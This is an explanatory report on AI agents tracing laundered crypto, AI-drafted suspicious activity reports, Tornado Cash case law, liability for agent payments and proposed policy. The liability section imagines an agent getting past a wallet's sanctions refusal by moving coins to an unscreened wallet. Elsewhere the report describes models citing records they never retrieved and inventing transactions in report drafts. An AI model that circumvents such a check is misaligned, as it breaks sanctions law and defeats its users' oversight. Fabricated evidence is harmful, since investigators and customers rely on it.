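These averages give every case the same weight, although one has 20 laundering transfers and another has 431,719. Across all the cases together, the agent found only about 12,000 of the 691,539 labelled transfers, or 1.7 percent. It found about 62 percent of those in the 21 smaller cases and less than 1 percent of those in the three largest (Upbit, Bybit and PlusToken).

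Some of the transfers the agent missed hardly matter. In the Lendf.Me case, it saw 193 labelled transfers that it didn't submit, but 192 of them moved no money. Other omissions were real failures. In the BadgerDAO case, the tools returned all 189 labelled transfers, but the agent submitted only six transfers. Only one was correct, and the agent had started with that one as a clue.

In the ATO case it made the opposite mistake and submitted 333 of the 334 transfers on file. Its recall was perfect, but its precision was 15 percent, and according to the labels, more than 99 percent of the addresses in its answer had no link to the laundering. The agent investigated each case only once in this comparison, so a second attempt might have gone better or worse.

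The labels are also imperfect. They come from two earlier studies, both co-written by Fu, that traced the money from public reports and known addresses. If the agent correctly identifies a transfer that those studies missed, its precision falls. This could partly explain low scores like the 8 percent precision in the Bitpoint case, where the labels cover only 52 of 7,439 transfers. The score also doesn't reflect transfers that both the agent and the earlier studies missed.

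### The Bybit case

The labels for Bybit mark 199,518 laundering transfers within 14 days. The agent used 48 of its 50 rounds, made 354 tool calls and processed 7.13 million tokens (word fragments). It submitted 2,085 transfers, of which 94 percent were correct, but it found only 0.98 percent of the labeled transfers.

A higher limit on rounds would probably not have solved this. The agent saw about 12 labelled transfers per tool call, so it would have needed about 16,000 calls to see them all. It also sometimes stopped before reaching the limit. On Upbit, it stopped after 34 rounds, having seen less than 1 percent of the labelled transfers.

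Fu and colleagues then ran four OpenAI models on Bybit three times each:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | Retention | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.64% | 1.95% | 52.24% | 4.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.46% | 2.19% | 4.58% | 2.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.00% | 1.82% | 2.37% | 3.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.41% | 0.89% | 3.67% | 1.38 |

Luna had the highest precision, but judging by these averages, it submitted only about 90 correct transfers per run, against about 2,000 for Astra. Sol saw more of the laundering than Astra but left out over 95 percent of what it had seen. A long investigation produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces older material with a summary. Fu and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent record of the evidence so that findings don't get lost.

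### Agents compared with scripts

A script can also trace money through many accounts. *ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026) compared AI agents to scripts on 31 tasks taken from the laundering of funds stolen from Bybit, each with 20 to 107 movements of money across Ethereum and Bitcoin. The agents and scripts had the same query limit per task and had to cite the ledger records that supported each movement.

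The best script examined every account one step from the start, then every account two steps away, and so on. It found 88 percent of the movements. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5 and kept a list of open leads, found 75 percent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 47 percent with the same model. The agents gave up too early. The best agent used 47 percent of its queries on average, and Codex once declined to follow further payments because it judged that this would take too many queries, although it had two thirds of them left.

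The agents were better than the scripts at stopping at the right point when following the money. When stolen coins reach an exchange, they are pooled with those of thousands of customers, so whatever the exchange sends out next probably belongs to someone else. The tasks named some of these services and left the solver to recognise the rest from their behaviour. When the best agent had looked at an unnamed service's outgoing payments and could have continued, it stopped 89 percent of the time. The scripts never stopped at an unnamed service before running out of queries.

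This made the agent's answers more precise than the best script's, at 92 percent against 78 percent. Both have an F1 of about 0.83 when it is calculated from their average precision and recall. The script is the better choice if missing a branch is a worse mistake than including an unrelated party, and the agent is better if the reverse is true. The agent's model fees were $9.40 per task. An obvious next step would be to have a script do the searching and a model decide only where to stop, but none of the systems compared did this.

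Agents had a larger lead in *CryptoFlowBench* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test based on 22 Ethereum incidents. Given a starting address, the best agent reconstructed paths with an F1 of 0.734, compared with 0.432 for the best conventional method. The rule-based tracers adapted for the test often continued into irrelevant accounts, which lowered their F1 scores. When the agent had to find the starting address itself, its F1 fell to 0.375, compared with 0.309 for the best conventional method. The choice of model also made a large difference, partly because of errors in formatting tool calls. One DeepSeek model scored 0.202 and followed the required format only about 10 percent of the time, so its score is a poor measure of its ability to trace money.

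### Testing a model on a theft it can't remember

A model may have read about a famous theft during training. Yu and colleagues left the names of Bybit and the North Korean hackers out of their tasks, but Anthropic's Claude Code still named the incident in 21 of the 31 transcripts they checked. In 29 of its 31 runs, it also cited records it had never retrieved. Those records supported most of its claims, but the rules counted only records it had retrieved before citing them, so its recall was 10 percent instead of 54 percent. An investigator would want the same rule, because a citation from memory may be wrong and looks the same as one the agent has checked.

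Shi, Adunts and Panagiotas (2025), in *GDS Agent for Advanced Graph Algorithmic Reasoning*, used GPT-5, whose training data end on 30 September 2024, almost five months before the Bybit theft, so it can't have learned about the case in training. They loaded about 17 million raw Ethereum transfers into a database, gave the model the address from which the thieves took the money, and asked for a ranked list of up to 100 laundering addresses. They scored the list against the 51 addresses that the FBI published five days after the theft.

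The test compared two arms. In one, GPT-5 used the GDS Agent, a set of ready-made network analysis tools with written instructions. One of these tools can rank accounts by how much of the money flowing out of a given address is likely to reach them. In the other arm, GPT-5 had access to the same database but had to write its own Python code. It called the same algorithms from that code in 27 of 30 runs, so the comparison measures the value of the packaged tools and instructions, not the algorithms. GPT-5 did the task 15 times in each arm at each of two settings for how long it reasons.

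| Result over 15 runs | GDS Agent, medium effort | Own code, medium effort | GDS Agent, high effort | Own code, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean found (of 51) | 27.0 | 18.4 | 31.6 | 19.4 |
| Median found | 30 | 2 | 39 | 27 |
| Runs finding 36 or more | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Runs finding 7 or fewer | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The medians at medium effort, 30 against 2, exaggerate the difference, and the means give a fairer comparison. Six runs went well in each arm, but eight of the 15 runs without the GDS Agent went badly, just enough to put the median among them. The packaged tools seem mainly to have prevented very bad runs. They also halved the time of a typical run at medium effort, to about six minutes. All three researchers work at Neo4j, which makes both the database and the tools, so an independent replication would be useful.

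Even with the tools, some runs failed badly. In one, only 1 of the 60 addresses the agent returned was on the FBI's list. The network algorithms had failed with memory errors, so the agent made two simpler rankings and chose the one that favoured accounts where money stayed. It excluded accounts that sent most of their money on, treating them as intermediaries, although laundering accounts usually do send money on. The ranking it rejected had 40 of the FBI's 51 addresses in its top 60.

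Precision was low throughout, with a median of 40 percent at best. This is partly unavoidable, since a list of 100 addresses that included all 51 would still score only 51 percent, and the FBI may not have published every address it knew. But some entries were clearly suspect, such as the pairs of nearly identical addresses in the list from one of the better runs. Scammers create such look-alikes and send small payments from them, hoping that someone will later copy the wrong address.

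Using GPT-5 makes the test cleaner, but much stronger models have come out since. A fair test of a current model would need reliable labels for a theft that happened after the model's training, such as the one from Binance in October 2026. The evidence also relies heavily on the Bybit case. AMLBench, ABF-Bench, CryptoFlowBench and the GDS Agent test all include it, and two of them use no other case.

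### RiskTagger and the wrongly accused

*RiskTagger* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also tests its system only on the Bybit theft. The system uses a Chinese language model, Qwen3-Max, in three stages. It first reads public reports about a theft and extracts facts such as the thieves' first address. It then examines the transactions of each account the money reached and rates the account's risk as high, medium, low or none. Finally, it writes a report for auditors. It extracted every fact correctly in the first stage, but this was a single, well-documented theft.

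RiskTagger rated 1,246 accounts as at least slightly suspicious. Two of the researchers then judged a sample of 113 accounts, including some that RiskTagger had cleared, and agreed with its rating for 95 of them, or 84.1 percent. Most of those 95 were easy cases, since 78 were low-risk or no-risk. Of the 17 accounts the researchers considered high-risk, RiskTagger rated only 10 as high-risk and the other seven as medium.

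It also rated one harmless account as high-risk. The account belonged to Bybit, the exchange that was robbed, and had traded large amounts with suspicious accounts, as one would expect after the theft. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a list of known exchange addresses would have prevented this error. Such a list would not protect a private person who sold a laptop for coins that turned out to be stolen.

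One mistake can also lead to others. When RiskTagger rates an account as high-risk, it then examines the accounts that received money from that account. If the first account actually belongs to an exchange, the recipients may be ordinary customers making withdrawals. A filter removes duplicates and small accounts, but a customer who withdrew a large sum could stay on the list.

One of the 11 high-risk ratings in the sample was wrong. If the same share of all 221 high-risk ratings were wrong, about 20 accounts would be wrongly suspected, although a sample of 11 is far too small for a reliable estimate. Lin and colleagues intend the system to help exchanges and wallet apps build blacklists. An exchange that trusted such a list could refuse to let an innocent customer withdraw money, and the customer might find it hard to prove where the coins came from. False alarms in banks cause similar trouble,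 but a blacklist can spread an error to every company that uses it. ABF-Bench's requirement that every claim cite retrieved records would help, because someone could check the evidence before acting on it. The records would show that a payment took place, but not that the recipient knew where the money came from.

### From past thefts to live tracing

In all these tests, the money had stopped moving. An agent working on a live theft would have to keep rechecking accounts it had already examined. Fu and colleagues propose replaying the transfers from past thefts in order, so that the agent sees each one only after it happened. This would also show whether an agent can keep up with the thieves. After the Binance theft, Tether froze its tokens within 37 minutes, and a typical GDS Agent run would have finished in that time. But the GDS Agent started with a prepared database, and most of its lists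 contained more wrong addresses than right ones by the FBI's count.

A fast and accurate list is also useful only to the extent that someone can act on it. Companies had frozen only about 3 percent of the Bybit money by early March 2025.

Most of the tests also cover only Ethereum, so they miss what happens to money after it leaves through a bridge. *LOCARD* (Yu and Knottenbelt, 2026) describes how a system can trace such money backwards from the second blockchain. The system searches the first chain for transfers made shortly before the payout, converts their value at the exchange rate of the time, and discards any that were too small to have funded it. Several unrelated transfers may remain, but if the candidates for several payouts lead back to the same earlier address, that address is more likely to be the common source. ABF-Bench does include bridges. On that benchmark, Codex reported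 only 44 percent of the bridge crossings whose records it had retrieved, because it failed to use the note attached to a deposit to find the matching Bitcoin payment.

There is little public evidence that investigators use AI agents to trace stolen funds in open cases. Fu and colleagues describe tracing as still largely manual, and none of these studies reports that a police force or tracing firm used its system in an open case. Investigators may have private tools that work better, and they have good reason not to describe them. There is more evidence from banks, some of which are testing language models on their suspicious activity reports.

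### Drafting suspicious activity reports

An American bank generally has 30 days after it detects suspicious activity to file a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The hardest part of the report is the narrative, which explains who did what, when and how. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi et al., 2025) cites a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes.

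They first gave case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were good for simple cases. In complicated ones, the models invented transactions and conversations even when told not to add anything, and checking the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably invent less. But a report may rest on hundreds of payments, and a reviewer still has to catch even a single invented one.

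In their own system, one program hides names and account numbers before any text goes to an outside company's model. Others identify the likely type of crime and look for warning signs, such as logins from unexpected places. A language model then writes the draft, another component checks its amounts, dates and names against the original data, and a human investigator edits the result.

Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. Naik and colleagues divided the average scores by 5 and reported the results as 70 percent completeness and 61 percent time savings. The 61 percent comes from an average efficiency score of 3.06, barely above the middle of the scale, and the lowest possible score would have come out as 20 percent. The investigators apparently found the drafts useful, but the study doesn't show how much time they saved.

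Human review matters more for these reports than for most office writing because the reports are secret. If a model invents a payment and the reviewer misses it, the error goes into a government database, and the customer can't correct it.

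## Tornado Cash and legal responsibility for software that moves money

An American bank is responsible for the suspicious activity reports it files, even if a language model wrote the drafts. Responsibility is less clear when software moves money by itself. US courts have examined this closely in the case of Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum. The mixer doesn't use AI, but the courts had to decide what the law can do about code that keeps running after its makers have given up control, and when those makers are guilty of a crime.

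### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash consists mainly of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run when someone sends them a transaction. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and others put them on Ethereum in 2019. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), an appeals court opinion, describes how a user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool that accepts only that amount. The user receives a password and can later withdraw the same sum to a different address. If five people have each made one deposit, an outsider who sees a withdrawal and has no other clues has a one in five chance of guessing whose it is. Each additional user, whether honest or a thief, makes the others harder to identify, and with thousands of users guessing becomes almost hopeless.

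The developers could change the pools until 2020, when they held a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that ended their control over at least twenty contracts, including the pools. Since then nobody has been able to alter, remove or stop those contracts.

People still controlled other parts of the system. A withdrawal requires a fee in ether, and a user who sends ether to a new address to pay it may reveal the connection they wanted to hide. Third parties called relayers solve this by paying the fee and deducting it, plus their own charge, from the withdrawal. A separate contract, which can still be changed, keeps a register of relayers. For most relayed withdrawals, it collects a further fee and passes it to people who have locked up a token called TORN so that they can vote. They can vote on optional features but not on the pools.

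### The sanctions and the users who sued

On 8 August 2022 the U.S. Treasury (2022) put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from using it. Treasury said more than $7 billion had been laundered through the mixer since 2019. The three thefts it listed account for about $559 million, or 8 percent of that amount, most of it stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The $7 billion is probably closer to the total that went through the mixer, lawful or not. Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 had links to money laundering.

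The Treasury's main complaint was that Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to impose effective controls against launderers. The sanctions covered its website and 37 smart contracts, including the ones nobody could change.

Six users sued, and several of them had good reasons for wanting privacy. Banks normally keep their customers' payments private, but on a public blockchain, anyone who learns who owns an address can read its whole transaction history. Tyler Almeida had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without becoming a target for Russian hackers. Kevin Vitale started using it after someone linked his crypto activity to his home address.

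The government also had a serious argument for the sanctions. North Korea put more than 65 percent of its stolen crypto through mixers in 2021, up from 21 percent in 2019, and spent the proceeds on its weapons programmes. Since a mixer works better with more users, even a lawful deposit helps hide the stolen money in the same pool. But unlike ordinary sanctions, which forbid people to deal with a listed person, these forbade Americans to use a tool, even for payments in which no criminal took part.

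### Code that nobody owns

The government relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law that allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The district court in Texas deferred to the Treasury's definition of property and ruled for the government. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the court accepted that Tornado Cash was an entity, that the contracts were its property, and that the organisation behind the mixer had an interest in them because the contracts earned it revenue.

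On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the court interpreted the word "property" for itself and found that the unchangeable contracts lacked three hallmarks of property: ownership, control and the ability to exclude others. The district court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which also carries out transactions without a person present, but the appeals judges replied that a vending machine has an owner.

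This reasoning is convincing for the pools but applies to little else. The argument about revenue fits the relayer register better, since the register collects the fee and people can still change it. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the appeals court also didn't decide whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an entity. Willett called the concerns about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" and left it to Congress to update the law.

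The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The same day, government lawyers told the district court that the case was now moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide (U.S. Department of Justice, *Notice*, 2025). The users objected because the Treasury could list the mixer again, and in April the court ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. The delisting did not cover Semenov, according to *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a statement by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that welcomed the decision.

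### The case against Roman Storm

Prosecutors in New York charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023, while the sanctions were still in force. The U.S. Treasury (2023) sanctioned Semenov at about the same time, and its account shows why the developers' knowledge mattered. In April 2022 Semenov learned that an address on the sanctions list was sending money through the mixer. The address held hundreds of millions of the $620 million stolen from Ronin, a cross-chain bridge. The founders then added sanctions screening to their website but, according to the Treasury, knew it would be easy to evade. Screening on the website doesn't stop a listed address from sending money directly to the pools, which accept deposits from anyone.

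Storm argued that he had written software, never held users' money and could not stop the pools. The prosecutors argued that he and his partners had run a business around the pools and profited from it while knowing that criminals were using it. The case is difficult because both descriptions can be true. Storm could not have stopped Lazarus from using the pools in 2022, but the founders could have closed the website or changed how the relayers worked, which would have made the mixer less convenient for both thieves and honest users.

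In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Despite the offence's name, prosecutors relied on a part of the law about transmitting money that the defendant knows comes from crime. Before the trial they had dropped the claim that Storm failed to register. The jury couldn't agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors said they wanted to retry him on the other two charges.

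The conviction is consistent with the appeals court's ruling because the judges in the sanctions case decided whether code was property, while the jury decided what one person had known and done. Pertsev's case shows how much a developer's legal responsibility can depend on the country. A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison.

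Operators who hold their users' coins have a weaker defence than Storm's. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that held its users' coins, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026. He disputed that he was the operator, so the case depended partly on forensic evidence linking him to the mixer. The court found that evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

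### When an AI agent makes a forbidden payment

Suppose a shop owner in Ohio asks an AI agent to exchange $20,000 in stablecoins for euros at the best available rate. The agent finds a good offer and sends the money to an exchange that is under US sanctions. The shop owner has never heard of the exchange and didn't see the agent choose it. A start-up built the agent, which runs on another company's language model and pays through a third company's wallet app.

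The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can fine it. Civil sanctions liability is strict, so the U.S. Department of the Treasury could penalise the shop owner even for an honest mistake. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is larger, so in theory the shop owner could owe many times the $20,000. In practice the Treasury takes the circumstances into account, and it says it has treated compliance programmes and blockchain tracing as mitigating factors. A criminal sanctions case requires a wilful violation, and money laundering charges require some form of knowledge.

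Courts have not settled how these rules apply to AI agents, but a likely division looks like this:

| Party | Strict civil liability under sanctions | Laws that require knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| User | Most exposed, because it is the user's money and instruction | Usually safe after an honest mistake, but not after ignoring warnings |
| Developer of the agent | Exposed if it runs the service that arranges payments, less clearly if it only published code | Depends on what it learned about misuse and what it then did |
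| Wallet provider | Exposed if it holds the money and sends it, less clearly if the user holds the keys | A provider that screens payments has records that may show what it knew |
| Model company | Far from the payment, but exposed if its own customer is under sanctions | Requires evidence that the company knew about this use |

Under strict liability, the user faces the greatest legal risk, although they may understand the system least. The wallet provider is often better placed to prevent the violation, because every payment passes through its software and it can check the recipient against the sanctions list. If it holds customers' money, it must also register with FinCEN and meet duties under the Bank Secrecy Act. The rules differ for an app that only helps users sign their own payments. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 law on stablecoins, excludes some such software from its definition of a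 digital asset service provider, but that exclusion doesn't exempt the wallet provider from sanctions law.

The model company probably faces more risk from its own customers. US sanctions forbid Americans to provide services to a blocked person, and access to a language model is a service. If a North Korean government worker pays for an account under a false name, the company could break the rules even if the worker only asks for help with a web page. The shop owner's payment is different, because the company served a lawful customer and had no part in choosing the exchange. A model company that also runs the agent and connects it to a wallet takes on the developer's risks too.

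The case is harder if the agent bypasses a sanctions check. Suppose the wallet app refuses the payment because the exchange is on the sanctions list. The agent, still trying to get the best rate, moves the coins to another wallet that doesn't screen payments and tries again. A human employee who did this would probably be guilty of evasion, and the law might attribute the employee's knowledge to the employer. If the agent's log contains the words "this address is under sanctions" but no human read it, it is unclear whether anyone knew that in the legal sense.

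Prosecutors would therefore look for a person who saw the warning or deliberately avoided seeing it. If the user had told the agent to avoid services that check sanctions lists, that would be strong evidence against the user. The developer might have a good defence the first time its agent bypassed a sanctions check. Once the developer had received a report of this, its position would be more like Semenov's in April 2022, and a superficial fix might not help much.

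Strict liability doesn't depend on what anyone knew, so it gives everyone a reason to check. It also removes any protection a company might otherwise gain from ignorance, for example by deleting its logs. But users can't sensibly inspect every route an agent considers, and small developers may be unable to bear the risk. An easy precaution would be to make agents stop and ask a person whenever a wallet refuses a payment. If the user then approves another route, a court also has a human decision to judge.

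The Tornado Cash ruling offers little legal protection to any of these parties. An AI agent needs a computer to run on and usually an account with a model company, and someone can shut down either, so an agent is closer to the vending machine than to Tornado Cash's pools. Even if somebody built an agent that nobody could stop, the ruling concerned a tool, not the money of a sanctioned person who uses it.

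### The Treasury's report to Congress

Many of the unsettled questions concern who should have to check a payment when no bank is involved. In its March 2026 report, the U.S. Department of the Treasury recommends that Congress specify which participants in decentralised finance have anti-money-laundering duties. Decentralised finance services run on smart contracts instead of through a company that holds customers' money. The duties would depend on each participant's role and risks, and could cover a service effectively controlled by a few people who hold its voting tokens.

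This would mainly affect layering. In a system like Tornado Cash, it could apply to the people who run the website or the relayers, but not to the pools. According to the report, some companies that run relayers, or servers that pass users' requests to a blockchain, already rate the risk of each wallet and refuse transactions above a certain score. These refusals make the service harder to use, though a determined thief can look for another way to reach it.

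Some people who responded to the Treasury objected to identity checks in decentralised finance as a threat to privacy. Others proposed a compromise based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else. A user could show that a bank had verified their identity without telling the pool who they were. This answers much of the privacy objection, but people whom no bank will verify would still be shut out. It also wouldn't work for existing pools that can't be changed, because no one could add the check.

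The report also proposes a "hold law" that would protect institutions from liability if they voluntarily and temporarily hold crypto they suspect is involved in crime while they investigate. This would mainly affect cash-out, and the Treasury considers it particularly useful for stablecoins. An exchange that now hesitates because its customer might sue could hold the funds immediately, and the freezes after the Binance theft showed that minutes can matter.

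Freezes would hurt innocent customers who lose access to their money, perhaps because tracing software wrongly linked them to a theft. Legal protection would also give exchanges less reason to be careful. The Treasury suggests short investigations, transparency about freezes and consumer protection, but leaves the details to Congress. A fixed time limit and a right to compensation for careless mistakes would address most of these concerns, though compensation would restore some of the liability that the law is meant to remove.

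A third recommendation would allow the Treasury to prohibit or restrict certain transfers involving foreign threats even if they don't depend on a correspondent account (an account one bank holds at another). Crypto transfers don't need such accounts, so the change would help the Treasury act against foreign exchanges that launderers use to cash out. Lawful customers of those exchanges would also lose access, much as Almeida and Vitale lost access to the mixer.

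Financial institutions told the Treasury that blockchain tracing and new AI systems can be too expensive for small firms. If the rules effectively require these tools, large companies will find it easier to comply than small ones, and customers may have fewer firms to choose from.

### The dispute over the Clarity Act

Congress has had a chance to answer some of these questions in the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a bill to set general rules for the American crypto industry. The House passed a version in July 2025. On 15 September 2026 the Senate failed to advance the bill, with Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

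The 49 to 50 vote was on a procedural motion to take up the bill, however, and the bill was still awaiting further action on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis, a supporter, accused the Democrats of rejecting protections for customers' funds, but the Senate had not voted on those provisions separately. It had not voted separately on the liability of software developers either, so the result doesn't show what most senators think about it.

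Developers want the law to state that someone who writes software but never controls users' money is not a money transmitter, and drafts of the bill have included such a clause. It would protect programmers from prosecution for what strangers do with their code, but critics in both parties fear that it would also protect people who knowingly build tools for launderers. A clause based only on control could favour Storm where the pools are concerned and leave the jury's question about knowledge unanswered. Congress could instead protect developers unless they intend to help criminals, but developers would then still face trials over their intent.

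The clause would matter to evaders mostly in layering, where they depend on software that other people maintain. It doesn't reduce honest users' privacy and might give them more tools to choose from. It would be less help to companies that run AI agents with access to customers' wallets, because those companies may have the control that the clause requires developers to lack.

### Identity checks for agents and cloud customers

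Arnold proposes "know-your-API" standards, under which an AI agent would need an identity token linked to a verified individual to use a financial institution's programming interface. The U.S. Department of the Treasury writes that digital identity can cover things other than people, such as wallets, organisations and devices. AI agents could fit the same category.

Such a token would apply when an agent gains access to accounts. It would help a bank find the person behind a forbidden payment and let the shop owner prove which agent had acted, but it would not show whether a payment was lawful. A launderer could also pay to use someone else's token, just as AudiA6's operators used accounts in other people's names. An agent that clicks through a bank's ordinary website might not have to show a token.

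How much privacy people lose depends on who can read the name. If every shop and bank can, they can use the token to follow a person's agents around the internet. An issuer could instead confirm only that a verified person exists, and reveal the name under a court order. That is better for privacy, but the issuer still holds a list that hackers would like to steal.

Arnold would also require cloud companies to verify customers who rent enough computing power to run networks of AI agents. This "compute-KYC" is meant to stop evaders before their agents reach a bank. It relies on AI-enabled evasion needing a lot of computing power, which is doubtful. An agent can run on a cheap computer and send its requests to a model company, so the cloud provider sees little unusual. An evader with an open-weight model and their own hardware wouldn't need a cloud provider.

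Identity checks on cloud customers would still catch careless ones and give investigators useful records. But they would also require researchers, small businesses and people in countries with poor identity documents to prove who they are before renting a computer. Checking only customers who use a large amount of computing power would spare most of these people, but it would also spare most launderers, whose work needs far less computing power than training a large model.

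The same paper suggests circuit breakers, which would freeze payments for human review if an agent moved money through too many jurisdictions too quickly, such as ten in ten seconds. This would affect layering through banks without requiring the customer's identity. But an evader could slow down, and a company that pays many suppliers at once might have its wages and invoices frozen. The proposal would not work on a public blockchain that has no operator to stop the payments.

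### Pooling payment data

One RUSI proposal, a "National Security Data Enclave", would address the largest weakness in the controls, which is that when money is layered through several institutions, each now sees only a fragment of the activity. Banks would put cross-border payment data into an isolated computer system, with names replaced by codes, and use the data only to train AI models that look for the financing of weapons programmes. The law would exempt the banks from the usual liability under consumer privacy rules.

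Arnold supports it with Project Hertha, a Bank for International Settlements experiment in which AI models were 26 percent better at finding previously unseen criminal behaviour. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the older methods found. If they caught 40 cases in 100, a 26 percent improvement would mean catching about 50, which would be useful but would still miss about half.

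Replacing names with codes gives limited protection. Public blockchains already do this, and their users can lose their privacy when someone links a single address to them. A few known payments, such as a monthly rent and a donation on a particular day, might identify a bank customer in the pooled data just as easily. Vitale could try to avoid this with a mixer, but a bank customer couldn't opt out of the enclave. The exemption would also leave customers with a weaker claim if their data leaked.

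Supporters can reply that the data would stay inside the enclave, and that criminals already train their models on stolen records. Strict limits on who may search the data, and for what, would reduce the danger without removing it. Banks could also share what a model has learned while keeping payment data at each bank. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to describe, without sharing sensitive data, how criminals move money around the world. If this approach works about as well as pooling the data, the case for the exemption becomes much weaker.

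## Does AI help evaders or defenders more?

The RUSI paper predicts that AI will help evaders more than it helps banks, which is partly why Arnold wants banks to pool their payment data. TRM Labs claims the two sides have gained about equally. Neither source measures the gains of both sides, so the cases are a better place to start than the forecasts.

### The cases compared

The table applies the same three questions to each case. The answers in the last column are judgements.

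| Case | Did the criminals use a language model? | For which step? | Would it have worked without one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft (2026) | No sign of AI agents, though a model could have helped write the script | None known | Yes, the same group laundered the Bybit money in a similar way |
| OnlyFake (2021–2024) | None known, but the site used image generators | None known | Yes, it probably sold documents before it had any AI |
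| AudiA6 (2022–2025) | None alleged | None known | Yes, with stolen and purchased identities |
| North Korean remote workers | Yes | Getting jobs and doing the work | Yes, but perhaps with fewer or better-trained workers |
| A7 (since 2024) | None reported | None known | Yes, with clerks, bank accounts and a state-owned bank |
| JadePuffer (2026) | Yes, an AI agent | Breaking in and encrypting data | Yes, if a skilled attacker had done the work by hand |
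| Aurora (2026) | Yes, AI agents | Planning attacks and moving through networks | Probably, with more labour |

Three of the seven cases have good evidence that people used language models, in each case to get jobs or break into computers. No case shows a model being used to move the money. This could mean that AI adds little to laundering, or that investigators can't see its use on a public ledger.

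The cases are also a poor guide to current models, because OnlyFake and AudiA6 did most of their known business before 2026.

### The argument that evaders gain more

The argument in the RUSI paper has four main premises:

1. AI lets evaders act faster than banks and authorities can respond.
2. AI makes forged documents and invented companies cheap.
3. An evader can choose among many institutions and needs only one of them to fail.
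4. Rules change slowly.

Arnold concludes from these that AI could increase sanctions evasion "to levels that overwhelm" the people trying to detect it, and expects that governments and companies will have to adapt within three to five years.

Thieves have a head start. The *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) from Global Ledger, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that in about 76 percent of 255 thefts, the money moved before anyone publicly reported the theft. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* describes a study by the security firm Blockaid of 60 attacks between January and August 2026. The median time before the first transfer was 17 minutes, and in 13 of the 59 attacks with usable data it was less than a minute.

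It is less clear that thieves are getting faster, or that AI has much to do with it. Global Ledger's headline about speed compares only the fastest theft in each half of 2025, in which the first transfer took four seconds and then two. The average time to the first transfer rose from 15 hours to nearly 19, and the average time until the last of the money reached an exchange or a mixer rose from about 8 days to 10.6. Thieves can move money within seconds, but a simple script can do that without a language model.

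The second premise has better support. In FATF's *Horizon Scan*, which also describes the laundering scenarios, the EU police agency Europol reports that ready-made AI tools let low-skilled offenders do things that used to take expertise. TRM Labs has seen sellers offer packages of false documents that include a passport, proof of address and lawyers' letters. But cheap forgeries make it cheaper to open an account only if the bank relies on how the documents look, and a bank that reads the passport's chip doesn't.

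The third premise is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on AI. Suppose 19 banks each stop 99 percent of false applications and a twentieth bank stops half. The average bank stops about 97 percent, but an evader who has found the twentieth bank gets through half the time. Transparency International U.S. (2026) cites a similar warning from FATF that gaps in one country can have global consequences, because crypto crosses borders by design.

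AI could help evaders find banks with weak controls. Arnold expects AI agents to test the defences of many institutions and send money through those with the lowest standards. FATF imagines bots that read its published country evaluations to find countries with weak controls, though a human specialist can do that too. Using AI to test banks directly would save more labour, but each test is an application or a payment that leaves a record. A weak bank that suddenly attracts a lot of unusual business may also lose its accounts at other banks, which it needs to send money abroad.

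FATF finds no consistent or enforceable global standard for regulating AI. Arnold says banks hesitate to use the most capable detection models because they can't explain the models' decisions to supervisors. US enforcement of existing rules has also weakened. *The Money Laundering Surge* (Corwell, 2026), an article for the consultancy Kroll, reports that American penalties for failures in money laundering and sanctions controls fell by 61 percent in 2025, and that it was the first year in more than 20 in which no US bank faced a major one. The tax office that inspects crypto firms and other non-banks lost a third of its staff, leaving it with 139 agents. A rule that would bring investment advisers under the money laundering laws won't take effect until 2028.

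Kroll sells compliance advice, so it has a reason to make the gaps look alarming. One or two large cases can also change a year's total fines. Worldwide, penalties fell by only 18 percent because steep increases in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia partly offset the American decline. That decline is a political choice that a later government could reverse.

Even if all four premises are true, Arnold's conclusion needs a fifth premise, that evasion attempts will grow faster than defenders' ability to check them. In support, Arnold notes that much document checking is still manual and that privacy law keeps a bank in Singapore from training its detection model on a London bank's transactions. Evaders can train their models on any data, including leaked records.

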